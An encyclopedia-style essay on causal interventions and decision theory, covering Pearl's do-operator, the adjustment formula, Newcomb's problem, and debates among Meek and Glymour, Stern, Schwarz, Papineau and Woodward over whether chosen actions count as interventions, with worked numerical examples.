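# Whether an agent's actions count as causal interventions when others predict its choices

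## Interventions, correlated choices and Newcomb's problem

In causal modelling, an intervention is a change to one variable that occurs independently of the other causes of the outcome under study. A researcher who assigns a drug by coin toss intervenes on who takes it, but a patient who takes the drug because she feels ill does not, since her illness also affects whether she recovers. Some philosophers and computer scientists apply this idea to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given her beliefs and aims. They hold that a rational agent evaluates each option as though choosing it were an intervention on her own behaviour. This view faces a problem when someone has predicted the choice from its causes and has already acted on the prediction, because the choice is then correlated with the circumstances the agent faces, and an intervention is supposed to be free of such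 correlation. Philosophers disagree about whether such a choice can be an intervention, and about whether rational choice requires it to be one.

### Reading a dial and setting it

The standard example is a barometer. Falling atmospheric pressure lowers the needle and also brings a storm, but the needle has no effect on the weather. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm. If she instead opens the case and pushes the needle down herself, she does nothing to cause a storm, and she learns nothing about whether one is coming, provided she didn't check the sky first.

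A causal graph records this structure. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself:

dial ← pressure → storm

Pressure is a common cause of the dial reading and the storm, so the two are correlated although neither influences the other. For an observer who already knows the pressure, the dial gives no further information about the storm, so pressure is said to screen off the dial from the storm. According to Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, W screens off the correlation between X and Y when P(X and Y | W) = P(X | W) P(Y | W) but P(X and Y) ≠ P(X) P(Y).

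Suppose pressure is low on half of all days, a storm follows on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of the others, and the dial reads low on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of the others. When the dial reads low, the pressure is low with probability 0.9, so the chance of a storm is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73%. When the dial reads high, the chance is 17%.

This dial sometimes errs, and the graph leaves out whatever makes it err, such as friction in the needle. Causal modellers collect such omitted influences in an error term, one for each variable. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, treats a graph as shorthand for a set of equations, each of which gives a variable as a function of its direct causes and its own error term. For the barometer they are:

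- pressure = e₁
- dial = f(pressure, e₂)
- storm = g(pressure, e₃)

Pearl assumes that the error terms are statistically independent of one another. This works more as a rule for drawing the graph than as a strong assumption. Sjölander (2026) explains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that if an omitted factor influenced both the dial and the storm, the modeller would have to take it out of the error terms and give it its own node. A well-drawn graph therefore shows every common cause of the variables in it.

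### The do-operator

To represent someone setting the dial to low, Pearl replaces the equation for the dial with "dial = low" and leaves the other equations unchanged. This removes every arrow into the dial on the graph. The 1995 paper uses the notation set(a) for this operation. Pearl's later notation, now standard, is do(A = a), or do(a) for short. It distinguishes setting A to a from observing that A = a.

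With the arrow from pressure gone, the dial no longer tells anyone about the pressure, and the chance of a storm goes back to its average over all days:

- P(storm | dial = low) = 73%
- P(storm | do(dial = low)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%
- P(storm | do(dial = high)) = 45%

The last two figures are equal because setting the dial has no effect on the storm. The gap between the 73% and the 45% comes entirely from the common cause.

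This procedure doesn't require anyone to be able to reach the needle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* points out that Pearl's definition leaves open whether any actual or even possible cause could carry out the change. So do(a) can describe a hypothetical intervention that a reasoner supposes only to work out a causal effect, even if nothing ever performs it. For example, the moon's gravity causes the tides, and an oceanographer can calculate how a weaker pull would change them without a plan for weakening it.

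### What makes a change an intervention

A free action is not necessarily an intervention. If an experimenter reads a pressure gauge and freely chooses to set the dial to match, the dial will still predict storms, because its setting depends on the pressure. This is so even though nobody forced her and, as a libertarian about free will may say, nothing determined her choice. A subtler problem arises when an action affects the outcome by another route. If a doctor gives patients an inert drug and they recover because being treated cheers them up, the doctor's action causes the recovery, but not through the drug.

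The philosopher James Woodward, partly in work with Christopher Hitchcock, drew up conditions that exclude both cases. Let I be whatever brings about the change (a coin toss, a hand on the needle), A the variable that changes, and Y the outcome of interest. In plain words:

- M1: I alone settles the value of A, so that the earlier causes of A no longer operate on it.
- M2: I does not influence Y by any route that bypasses A. The inert drug fails here.
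- M3: No cause of I also influences Y by a route that bypasses A. The experimenter with the gauge fails here, because pressure moves her hand and also brings the storm.
- M4: I leaves the other causes of Y at the values they had, apart from any that lie on the path from I through A to Y.

Woodward defines an intervention relative to an outcome, so a single act may be an intervention with respect to one outcome but not another.

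The conditions combine two requirements, and an action can meet one without the other. M1 requires the old causes of A to stop operating. The rest, especially M3, are meant to make the change independent of the other causes of Y. The experimenter with the gauge meets M1, since her hand has replaced the mechanism inside the case, but she still fails to break the correlation. It is at least as common for an action to be independent while M1 fails. For example, a commuter may sit on the left side of the train out of habit. Nothing overrides the habit, so M1 fails. But as long as her habit is unrelated to whether the train runs late, her seat is independent of the causes of lateness, and an observer could infer from the correlations alone that seating has no effect on lateness.

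P(y | a) equals P(y | do(a)) when the act is independent of the other causes of the result. Papineau therefore defines a putative cause as an intervention if the way it comes about decorrelates it from the other prior causes of the result without disturbing any other dependency. He adds that other causes can make an act look more or less effective than it is only if they are correlated with it, in which case the act is confounded. The commuter's choice of seat is unconfounded, so it is an intervention on Papineau's definition, though Woodward's M1 would exclude it. The difference between the two definitions matters less than one might expect for choices that others have predicted, because the problem there is a lack of independence, which disqualifies an act under both.

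### Working out an effect from observation

Often nobody can intervene, and the analyst has only records of what people did and what happened next. If the records include the common causes, she can still compute the effect of an intervention with the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(a)) = Σₒ P(y | a, o) P(o)

Here o ranges over the values of the common causes. We find how often y follows a at each value of o, then average those rates, weighting each by the frequency of that value in the whole population. Plain conditioning instead weights by the frequency among cases where a occurred, which introduces confounding.

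Deleting the arrows into A does not change how the common causes are produced, so P(o | do(a)) = P(o). It also does not change how Y depends on A and the common causes, so P(y | do(a), o) = P(y | a, o). Substituting both into the ordinary rule for averaging over o gives the formula. In the barometer case, P(storm | low dial, pressure) depends only on the pressure, so the sum is again 45%.

Pearl proved that the formula is correct whenever the variables in o meet the back-door criterion. None of them may be an effect of A, and together they must block every path between A and Y that starts with an arrow into A. Holding a common cause fixed blocks the path through it. Adjustment also gives the right answer in some graphs that fail the criterion. The formula also needs each value of a to have positive probability at each value of o, since otherwise P(y | a, o) is undefined.

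An unmeasured common cause is the usual obstacle. In Pearl's opening example, farmers fumigate their soil to kill eelworms and so raise their oat yields. They insist on deciding which plots to treat, and they base the decision on last year's eelworm population, which the researchers do not know and which is strongly correlated with this year's. Fumigated plots may then do worse than untreated ones even if fumigation helps. Pearl shows that a longer formula can recover the effect here by using eelworm counts from the soil before and after treatment, but this depends on the details of the graph and is not guaranteed in general.

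### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had devised it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with specific numbers. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor, who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases, put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. She has since left, and the contents of the boxes will not change. The agent knows all this but does not know what she predicted.

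| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor's success needs some explanation. The simplest is that something about the agent, which may be called her disposition, leads her to choose as she does and also left traces that the predictor could pick up beforehand:

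prediction ← disposition → choice

Arrows also run from the prediction and the choice to the payoff. Sjölander draws no arrow from choice to prediction, because the prediction came first, and none from prediction to choice, because the agent does not know what the prediction was. The part of the graph shown above has the same shape as the barometer graph, with the choice in place of the dial and the prediction in place of the storm.

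Evidential and causal decision theory support opposite choices in Newcomb's problem. In evidential decision theory, the rational act is the one that would be the best news about the outcome. Each act's score is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by the ordinary conditional probabilities P(y | a). In causal decision theory, the rational act is the one with the best expected causal effect, and one way to score acts replaces P(y | a) with P(y | do(a)). Allan Gibbard and William Harper instead used the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I took both boxes, the opaque one would be full", and David Lewis used dependency hypotheses, which are complete hypotheses about how the outcomes the agent cares about depend causally on her acts. All these versions of causal decision theory support the same choice in Newcomb's problem.

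The evidential calculation is short if the predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing wins by $979,000. The causal calculation starts from the fact that the opaque box is already either full or empty. Let q be the agent's probability that it is full. Choosing cannot alter q, so the scores are:

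- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing wins by $1,000 whatever q is, and also whatever the prediction was, as each column of the table shows.

Decision theorists call an option dominant when it does better in every possible state of the world, but a dominant option is not always the best choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who argues that he should not study because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. The argument fails because studying makes passing more likely. The two-boxer's argument has the same form, but causal decision theorists say it succeeds because her choice does not affect whether the box is full. Their case therefore depends on there being no causal arrow from choice to prediction.

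The adjustment formula gives the causal result and shows how the disposition matters. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that half the people who face the boxes are disposed to take one, that people act on their disposition 99.5% of the time, that the predictor reads dispositions correctly 99.5% of the time, and that the two kinds of error are independent. Her predictions then match people's choices about 99% of the time. Among people disposed to take one box, the opaque box is full in 99.5% of cases whichever choice they make. Among the rest, it is full in 0.5%. Averaging over the two groups gives a 50% chance of a full box under both do(one box) and do(two boxes), so the scores are $500,000 and $501,000 respectively. If people never acted against their disposition, we could not apply the formula, because there would be no two-boxers with a one-boxing disposition from whom to estimate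 the conditional probability. Deleting the equation for the choice would still give an answer, but we could not confirm it from any record of what people had done.

The conflict does not depend on an uncanny predictor. If her accuracy is p, the evidential scores are equal when

p × $1,000,000 = (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000,

which gives p = 0.5005. At anything above 50.05% evidential decision theory recommends one box, so a predictor who barely outperforms a coin toss is enough. The break-even point is ½ plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With $100,000 in the transparent box it would be 55%.

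The conflict also does not require a predictor. According to the encyclopedia's article, its essential feature is an inferior act that is correlated with a good state but does nothing to promote it. The article mentions medical cases in which a single condition causes both a kind of behaviour and a disease. These cases have the same structure as the barometer example, with a human act in place of the dial, and they are much less fanciful than the boxes.

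People who take one box usually point out that one-boxers leave rich. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer who found a million dollars would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this answer assumes what is in dispute, because the predictor pays people according to the choice she expects them to make, however they arrive at it. Both sides can accept the graph and the correlation between the choice and the contents of the box, but they disagree about which theory of rationality is correct.

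### Three questions about an act

Discussions of such cases often conflate three questions: whether the act is an intervention, whether it has causal effects, and whether the agent should evaluate it as if it were an intervention.

Pearl's farmers show that an act can have effects without being an intervention. A farmer who fumigates a plot because it was full of eelworms last year has not performed an intervention with respect to the oat yield, because last year's eelworms influence both her decision and the harvest. The fumigant still kills eelworms, whatever her reasons for spreading it. When she considers whether to treat the plot, she wants to know how the yield with fumigation would compare with the yield without it on the same soil, which is a question about P(y | do(a)). She can ask this even if she knows why she is inclined to fumigate. Conversely, someone who sets a barometer by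 tossing a coin performs an intervention that has no effect on the storm.

Whether an act is an intervention depends on how it came about, not on whether it has effects. Even when we know both, further argument is needed to show how a rational agent ought to evaluate the act.

In the causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the choice and the payoff are confounded, because the disposition behind the choice also influenced what is in the opaque box. Taking the transparent box still adds $1,000 to the payoff, but the choice has no effect on the prediction. The remaining dispute is whether the agent should evaluate the choice by P(y | a) or by P(y | do(a)).

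One could instead challenge the graph by arguing that an agent who is really deliberating is no longer subject to her disposition, so her choice is an intervention after all. If she believes this, she will treat her choice and the prediction as probabilistically independent. The evidential score for two boxes then exceeds the score for one by $1,000, so evidential and causal decision theory both recommend taking two boxes. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes how treating options as interventions would let even evidential decision theory endorse the causal theorist's dominance reasoning, and raises doubts about this argument. The idea goes back to Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour's 1994 proposal to state causal decision theory as conditioning on an intervention.

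An agent may not be entitled to think of her own acts in this way. In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) observe that structural causal models simply identify actions with interventions, and they look for assumptions that would justify this. Papineau denies that actions are in general interventions, but holds that rational choice should follow causal effects. Anyone who accepts both of his claims needs a reason to evaluate a confounded choice by its causal effects, other than that the choice is an intervention.

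## Causal decision theory stated as conditioning on interventions

Evidential decision theorists rank options by conditional expected utility, using a formula that comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

CEU(a) = Σ P(y | a) V(a, y)

The sum runs over the possible states y, and V(a, y) is the value of doing a in state y. The agent chooses whatever she expects to leave her best off. Causal decision theorists have usually replaced this formula. Meek and Glymour (1994) argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of the dispute is misplaced. Both camps can keep the formula, with the evidential theorist conditioning on an event E, such as taking one box, and the causal theorist conditioning on an event I, an action to bring E about. Which event the agent should condition on depends on whether an intervention occurs when she decides.

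### The intervention to act

Taking one box and intervening to take one box sound like the same event. To separate them, Meek and Glymour add a variable to the causal graph:

prediction ← disposition → choice ← intervention

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, Stern (2016) requires that nothing else in the graph cause this variable and that it directly cause only the choice. For each option, the variable has a value that makes the agent choose that option, whatever the agent's disposition. It also has an idle value, under which the disposition produces the choice as usual. The variable is therefore an outside cause of the act, distinct from the act itself. Before the modeller added it to the graph, it was part of the choice's error term.

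The intervention's independence follows from the Causal Markov Condition, the main axiom of graphical causal modelling. Under this condition, once we hold a variable's direct causes fixed, it is probabilistically independent of everything it does not influence. The intervention has no causes in the graph to hold fixed, so it is independent of both the disposition and the prediction.

The disposition and the intervention can be independent even though both lead to the choice, because two causes of a common effect can be independent as long as nobody knows whether the effect has occurred. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern gives the example of a woman who eats lunch and dinner at restaurants with separate suppliers. Learning whether the lunch was contaminated would give her no evidence about the dinner. But if she falls ill and learns that the lunch was fine, she should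 suspect the dinner. For the agent facing the boxes, the common effect is her own choice, which she does not yet know.

### One formula, two calculations

Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time and the prizes are as before. Let q again be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Jeffrey's formula then gives:

| What the agent conditions on | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
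| The choice itself | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| An intervention to make the choice | $1,000,000 × q | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 |

The first row repeats the earlier evidential calculation with a less accurate predictor. In the second row, the intervention provides no evidence about the prediction, so q is the same for both options and the formula gives the causal scores.

If half the population takes each option, the expected payoff of leaving the intervention variable idle is $500,500, the average of the first row. This is because an agent who leaves the choice to her disposition is in the same position as a random member of the population.

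Pearl gets the second row by deleting the equation for the choice instead of adding a variable. Stern points out that on this approach P(y | do(a)) looks like a conditional probability but is not one, although the two methods can be translated into each other. In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber argues that post-intervention probabilities can count as conditional probabilities of a certain kind. A formal equivalence shows that the two methods give the same probabilities, but it does not settle whether anything in the agent's situation corresponds to the added variable.

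### Pearl and Hitchcock on acts as interventions

In his book *Causality*, Pearl distinguishes acts from actions. An act is behaviour seen from outside, as a result of the agent's beliefs, dispositions and surroundings. Other people can predict it and treat it as evidence about what led to it. An action is an option seen from inside, while the agent is still comparing consequences. Pearl holds that nobody can predict an action or use it as evidence, because it is still pending; once carried out, it becomes an act. He uses the do-operator for actions and scores them by P(y | do(a)). According to Stern, Pearl avoids the label "causal decision theory" because it might suggest that a noncausal theory could also guide decisions.

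Pearl's distinction between acts and actions does not by itself make an action independent of the agent's disposition. The two can be the same physical movement, described once before the agent decides and once after. She may have no prediction of her choice while she deliberates, but the predictor has already made one that may well be right.

Pearl also goes further than Meek and Glymour in holding that agents should represent themselves as intervening in every real decision. Stern (2019) notes in *Decision and Intervention* that Meek and Glymour take no stand on whether they should.

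Christopher Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016) extends the proposal to "exotic" decisions, in which an agent has information about the outcome of her choice, perhaps from a crystal ball. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells a woman who would enjoy smoking that her lungs will blacken. On Hitchcock's method, she first conditions on an intervention to smoke or to abstain, and then on the news about her lungs. Given that her lungs will be black either way, smoking is no further evidence of cancer, so she may as well smoke.

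However, this method can depart from causal reasoning. In a case that Stern credits to Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random tonight and break down its door. A homeowner's infallible crystal ball shows her door lying flat tomorrow morning. If she leaves the door alone, she should conclude that the burglar probably chose her house. If she kicks it down herself, her kick explains what she saw, and the chance that he chose her house is only 1 in 1,000. Conditioning on an intervention and then on the foreknowledge therefore favours kicking down the door, even though the kick is painful and has no influence on the burglar's choice. The fallen door is a common effect, like the food poisoning, but this time the agent already knows about it.

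Stern corrects for this by treating the foreseen event as though a separate intervention had produced it. Without such a correction, conditioning on interventions matches causal decision theory only when the agent has no advance information about the effects of her choice.

### What the proposal gains

A shared formula would help causal decision theorists answer the complaint that one-boxers end up richer. Stern, in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, finds their usual answer unsatisfying and is drawn to Meek and Glymour's alternative. On this alternative, an agent who intervenes to take both boxes can expect more than one who intervenes to take one, even though two-boxers in general do worse than one-boxers. An agent can then follow the causal theorist's advice and still choose what she expects to leave her best off.

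Graphs are also easier to use than some of the other tools of causal decision theory. Lewis's dependency hypotheses are so detailed that no one could form probability judgments about them. Gibbard and Harper's conditionals give the causal answer only when read so that supposing a different choice never leads the agent to suppose a different past. Stern observes that most people have no opinion about the correct semantics for such conditionals, yet they readily see that they cannot change their genes by deciding whether to smoke, which a graph with a few variables can represent directly.

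The proposal also makes the dispute partly about facts. Stern describes Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so yellowish skin is normally a sign of fatigue. But Moriah's intention to colour her skin is unrelated to her iron levels, so it gives her no reason to expect fatigue. An evidential decision theorist can agree, because the relevant evidence is her intention. In other cases the agent's decision may itself be an effect of the common cause, and Meek and Glymour then side with the evidential calculation. In a passage Stern quotes, they say their analysis does not place them neatly in either camp.

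This does not fully explain what divides the two camps, though. A typical two-boxer would still take both boxes if a neuroscientist convinced her that her choice was not an intervention, because her reason for taking both is that she cannot change what is in them.

### A choice with no error term

Schwarz (2017), in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, argues that causal decision theory does not need interventions, and that they may not even be available. He suspects that the terminology hides this problem, since an agent who is free to "intervene" in the everyday sense may be unable to do so in the technical sense.

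His first objection depends on why the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose that certain causal factors, C, fully determine whether the agent takes one box or two. C also produces the evidence the predictor consults, but unreliably. The evidence sometimes indicates one box when C will lead the agent to take both, and all the predictor's errors arise in this way. The evidence then has an error term, but the choice does not. An intervention on the choice would have to be one of its omitted causes, and since there are none, the causal theorist has no event to condition on.

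The agent still has to decide, even though C determines what she does. She therefore lacks libertarian free will, but Schwarz thinks an adequate decision theory should not presuppose it. He notes that almost nobody attributes such freedom to robots, yet robots face decisions, and many people study decision theory because they want to program robots.

An intervention to take one box has probability zero, so probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Pearl's method of deleting the equation for the choice still gives an answer. But a theorist who uses it is no longer conditioning on something that might happen, and so cannot use the shared formula.

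Stern reaches a similar conclusion about two other predictors. The first is right in every possible case, so no outside cause can set the agent's choice, because such a cause would sometimes make the choice differ from the prediction. The second is right 95% of the time as a matter of irreducible chance, so each choice has a 95% chance of matching the prediction whatever the agent does. Stern argues that an agent who faces either predictor cannot regard herself as intervening, but can still deliberate because she does not know what she will do. Similarly, someone can wonder whether to leave the house in five minutes even if it is already true that she will.

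Stern thinks that the evidential calculation gets these cases right and that the agent should therefore take one box. Schwarz keeps the recommendation to take both boxes but drops the intervention.

Meek and Glymour can reply that they never claimed every choice was an intervention. They restrict the causal calculation to agents who believe that circumstances beyond their control do not cause their acts. The agent in Schwarz's example believes that such circumstances do cause her act, so on their view she should condition on the choice itself and take one box. This reply is consistent and preserves the claim that a single formula can serve everyone, but it doesn't show that the formula expresses causal decision theory. Causal theorists think this agent should take both boxes too, since her choice has no more effect on the contents than anyone else's.

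Interventionists who want to recommend taking both boxes in every case need a stronger reply, and Stern constructs one for them. They can say that a choice is genuine only if it is causally autonomous from the other factors under consideration, and that norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, an agent who doubts that she is intervening should still choose on the assumption that she is.

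This works if the agent assigns some probability to intervening, but Schwarz's agent assigns it none. Either she has no choice, in which case decision theory provides no advice even though she is plainly weighing two options, or she must evaluate her options by supposing an intervention that she knows will not occur. The second option is Pearl's method, which gives the causal answer, but its defenders need to explain why she should base her decision on a supposition she knows is false. Stern himself accepts that the interventionist conception of choice may be too demanding.

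### Noise in the muscles

In Schwarz's second example, the choice does have an error term. C is the agent's general tendency to follow evidential or causal decision theory, but random electromagnetic fluctuations in her muscles can also cause her to take one box. These fluctuations are independent of C. If they also determine the choice whenever they occur, and affect the payoff only through the choice, they meet the formal definition of an intervention.

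Conditioning on do(one box) then means, in effect, conditioning on a muscle twitch. The calculation gives the result that causal theorists want, because a twitch is no evidence about the prediction. But the agent cannot produce a twitch by deciding to, and we may assume that her beliefs and desires make no difference to whether one occurs. She would be comparing two events that are not among her options, and the scores of those events give her no reason to prefer one deliberate choice to the other. (Schwarz adds a third objection, which he credits to Stern: an agent who is unsure of the objective chances may find even an intervention correlated with something it does not influence.)

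The natural reply is to require more of the added variable than independence. Stern says that an agent may regard herself as intervening only if the intention that results from her deliberation is among the omitted causes of her act. This condition excludes twitches, as well as a case Stern describes in which the predictor is right 95% of the time and fails only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The agent does not control the air pressure, so she should be certain that she is not intervening, even though the predictor is fallible.

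The proposal still covers some choices under this requirement. Moriah's intention to colour her skin qualifies because it is independent of her iron levels. Stern also imagines 100 people who face Newcomb's problem, ten of whom have temporarily acquired libertarian free will without knowing it. The predictor is always right about the other ninety and right half the time about these ten, so she is 95% accurate overall. Each person then has good grounds to be 10% confident that her own decision is an intervention.

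In the usual versions of Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor does well because she can tell what people will decide. The agent's disposition shapes her deliberation, and so her intention:

prediction ← disposition → intention → choice

An intention in this position lies on the path from the disposition to the choice, so it is not an outside cause of the choice. The requirement therefore answers the objection about noise only if the predictor misses something in the agent's own deliberation. If the predictor's mistakes come entirely from twitches or poor evidence, intending to take both boxes is at least as strong a sign of an empty box as taking them is, and conditioning on the intention favours taking only one box.

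## Papineau and Woodward on why an action need not be an intervention

Papineau argues that confounded choices are common, because whatever leads people to choose as they do often affects the result by another route too. They are not limited to unusual cases like Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted the choice. Woodward, in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, accepts that an action can fail to be an intervention for this reason, but he finds it plausible that many actions are interventions.

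### Papineau's argument

Another cause of a result can distort the apparent effect of an action only if that cause is correlated with the action. If the action is an intervention, it is not correlated with the other causes, so comparing results with and without the action measures its causal effect.

Papineau's second premise is the empirical claim that many background factors, known and unknown, influence both people's choices and the results they want. A choice that depends on such a factor is correlated with another cause of its result, so it is not an intervention. He concludes that actions are not generally interventions.

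He argues that if all actions were interventions, researchers could find out what an action does just by looking at records of who had done it and what had happened to them. They would never have to worry that a correlation between a choice and a result was spurious. They do have to worry about this, so not all the actions in their records can be interventions.

The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. The danger of confounding refutes the claim that every action is an intervention, so an analyst can't assume that a given action is one. But to show that a particular action is not an intervention, one has to know how it came about.

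### The expensive school

Papineau gives the example of a parent deciding whether to send a child to an expensive school. Schooling and household wealth both affect exam results, and wealth also affects the choice of school, because wealthier parents are more likely to afford the fees. He gives no figures, so the ones below are invented.

Of 1,000 children, half come from wealthy households. Eighty percent of wealthy households choose the expensive school, as do 20% of the others. Wealthy children pass their exams 90% of the time if they attend that school and 80% if they don't. For the other children, the rates are 60% and 50%.

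| | Expensive school | Ordinary school |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy households | 360 of 400 pass (90%) | 80 of 100 pass (80%) |
| Other households | 60 of 100 pass (60%) | 200 of 400 pass (50%) |
| All households | 420 of 500 pass (84%) | 280 of 500 pass (56%) |

The raw gap in pass rates between the schools is 28 points, but the expensive school raises the pass rate by only 10 points within each kind of household. The adjustment formula gives the same effect for the whole population, with 75% passing under do(expensive school) and 65% under do(ordinary school). The remaining 18 points come from wealth. Wealthy children make up 80% of the pupils at the expensive school and 20% at the ordinary one, and at either school a wealthy child is 30 points more likely to pass, so the difference in wealth adds 0.6 × 30 = 18 points.

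Here the raw correlation exaggerates a real benefit, whereas in Pearl's example of the fumigated fields it could hide one.

If a lottery assigned the places instead, each school would have the same mix of children and the raw gap would shrink to 10 points. The lottery would be an intervention, provided it left everything else working as before. Papineau warns that randomising does not guarantee this. For example, patients who know chance decided their treatment may become anxious, and the anxiety could undermine a mechanism that works in the general population. A school lottery could have a similar problem if losing families responded by hiring tutors.

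Every choice in these records was once pending, so the figures also bear on parents who are still deciding. A critic might object that a parent who is deliberating is in a different position from one who has already chosen, and Pearl's distinction between acts and actions suggests an objection of this kind. But if parents had intervened whenever they deliberated, the table would show a gap of 10 points. Even if deliberating puts a parent in a special position, it did not remove the correlation between her choice and her wealth.

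Choosing the school in order to improve exam results doesn't make the choice an intervention either. Papineau quotes Woodward's claim in *Making Things Happen* that a spurious correlation will not remain stable under efforts to use one variable to control the other. In the school case, whether the correlation remains stable depends on who is able to make the effort. Suppose that parents hear of the 28-point gap and that the share choosing the expensive school rises to 95% among the wealthy and 25% among the rest. The raw gap then grows to about 32 points, while the school's effect remains 10. More parents are now using the school as a means to better results, but their choices depend on wealth even more than before. Woodward's formal definition correctly excludes these choices, because M3 rules out a choice whose causes also affect the results by another route.

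### Free acts that are not interventions

Some philosophers have tried to explain causation through free action. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that a cause is something a free agent could use as an effective means of bringing about its effect. This account distinguishes causes from mere correlates only if a spurious correlation disappears when an agent freely produces one of the correlated events. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Woodward uses the barometer and inert drug cases described earlier to show that the correlation can persist.

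When the experimenter freely sets the dial to match the pressure, the dial still predicts storms, so Menzies and Price's test would wrongly count the dial reading as a cause of storms.

They could respond by requiring that the free act be uncorrelated with other causes. The encyclopedia entry objects that this requirement has nothing to do with what people usually mean by free action, and that it is still not enough. Suppose an experimenter picks patients by coin toss, so that her choice is uncorrelated with how ill they were. Taking the inert drug will still be correlated with recovery if being treated helps them. She could remove the correlation by giving the remaining patients a dummy pill, but this would improve the design of her trial without making her any freer.

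The drug case does not meet Papineau's definition either, because patients who swallow the drug also expect to get better, and that expectation is another cause of recovery. But the verdict depends on whether the cause in question is swallowing this particular drug, which has no effect, or receiving treatment, which helps patients recover. A doctor who wants her patients to recover and has nothing better to offer would still have a reason to give them the pill.

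According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some human actions are interventions, but they qualify because of their causal characteristics, not because they are free or human. An event that involves no agent can qualify for the same reason, and scientists often call such an event a natural experiment. Hausman (1997), in *Causation, Agency, and Independence*, had already argued that a theory of causation based on independence subsumes the agency theories. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, replies that his and Menzies's view is closer to Woodward's than Woodward believes.

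### Why many voluntary actions may still qualify

Woodward thinks it plausible that, as a matter of contingent fact, many voluntary human actions and many animal behaviours satisfy the conditions for an intervention. He uses "voluntary" only in the everyday sense that distinguishes pouring milk into one's coffee from spilling it. In one of his examples, a visitor to an unfamiliar house flips a wall switch and finds that a light goes on and off with it. In another, a baby whose leg is tied by a string to a mobile notices that the mobile moves when she kicks.

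He also describes a voluntary action that is not an intervention. In a badly designed clinical trial, an experimenter decides which patients will get a drug, and the patients' health subconsciously influences her decisions. She acts voluntarily, but her decisions are correlated with another cause of recovery. Since she is unaware of the influence, she could not discover the problem by asking herself whether she had acted deliberately.

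The visitor's action counts as an intervention because of facts about both her and the house. Whatever makes her flip the switch when she does is unrelated to the other things that affect the light. A resident who flips the same switch every evening at dusk, when a sensor also turns on the light, makes the same movement just as voluntarily, but her action is correlated with another cause of the light coming on. Even if someone disconnected the switch, she would still see the light come on at about the time she flipped it.

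Woodward claims only that, in ordinary circumstances, voluntary actions have the characteristics of an intervention "not always, but often enough". He uses this claim to support a psychological conjecture that people treat their own voluntary actions as interventions by default and learn about causes in this way. The limited claim is enough for that purpose, because the habit can be useful even if it sometimes misleads people. A theory of rational choice that assumed every choice to be an intervention would need a much stronger claim, which Woodward does not make.

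Neither Woodward nor Papineau counts how many actions qualify as interventions. Woodward's successful cases are simple movements with quick, visible results. Papineau's example is a major family decision with a long social history, and income can affect both the choice and the outcome in many ways. The claims "many voluntary actions are interventions" and "actions are not generally interventions" can both be true.

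### What the action changes

Woodward's estimate appears far too generous given M1, which requires A's earlier causes to stop operating. People act from habits, desires and beliefs, and usually nothing overrides these when they choose. So if A is the choice itself, hardly any ordinary choice meets M1, and the commuter's choice of seat did not.

This is because an action can appear in the causal model in two places. Woodward describes the visitor's flips as interventions on the position of the switch with respect to the state of the light, so the flip is the intervening event I and the position of the switch is A. M1 requires only that the flip alone settle the position of the switch, which it does, whatever the visitor's reasons for flipping it. The commuter's action also satisfies M1 if A is where she sits and I is her choosing to sit there.

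Papineau instead treats the action as the putative cause A and considers how it came about. His definition has no counterpart to M1, so the commuter's habit was no obstacle. If we apply Woodward's conditions to the action as I and Papineau's definition to the action as A, the two agree on all the cases discussed so far.

In the school example, the parent's decision is Woodward's I, the school the child attends is A, and the exam result is Y. The decision settles which school the child attends, so M1 holds. M3 fails because wealth influences the decision and also influences the result by routes that bypass the school, such as a quiet place to study at home. On Papineau's definition, the choice of school is not an intervention because it is correlated with wealth.

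### When someone has predicted the action

Suppose the wall switch is not connected to anything. The host has studied her guest's habits, predicted when he will flip it, and programmed a timer to change the light at those moments. The light changes whenever he flips the switch, so the wiring seems to him to work, but his flips are not interventions with respect to the light. His habits cause the flips and also influence the light through the host's prediction and her timer. This violates M3, and it makes his flips correlated with the timer, so they fail Papineau's definition too.

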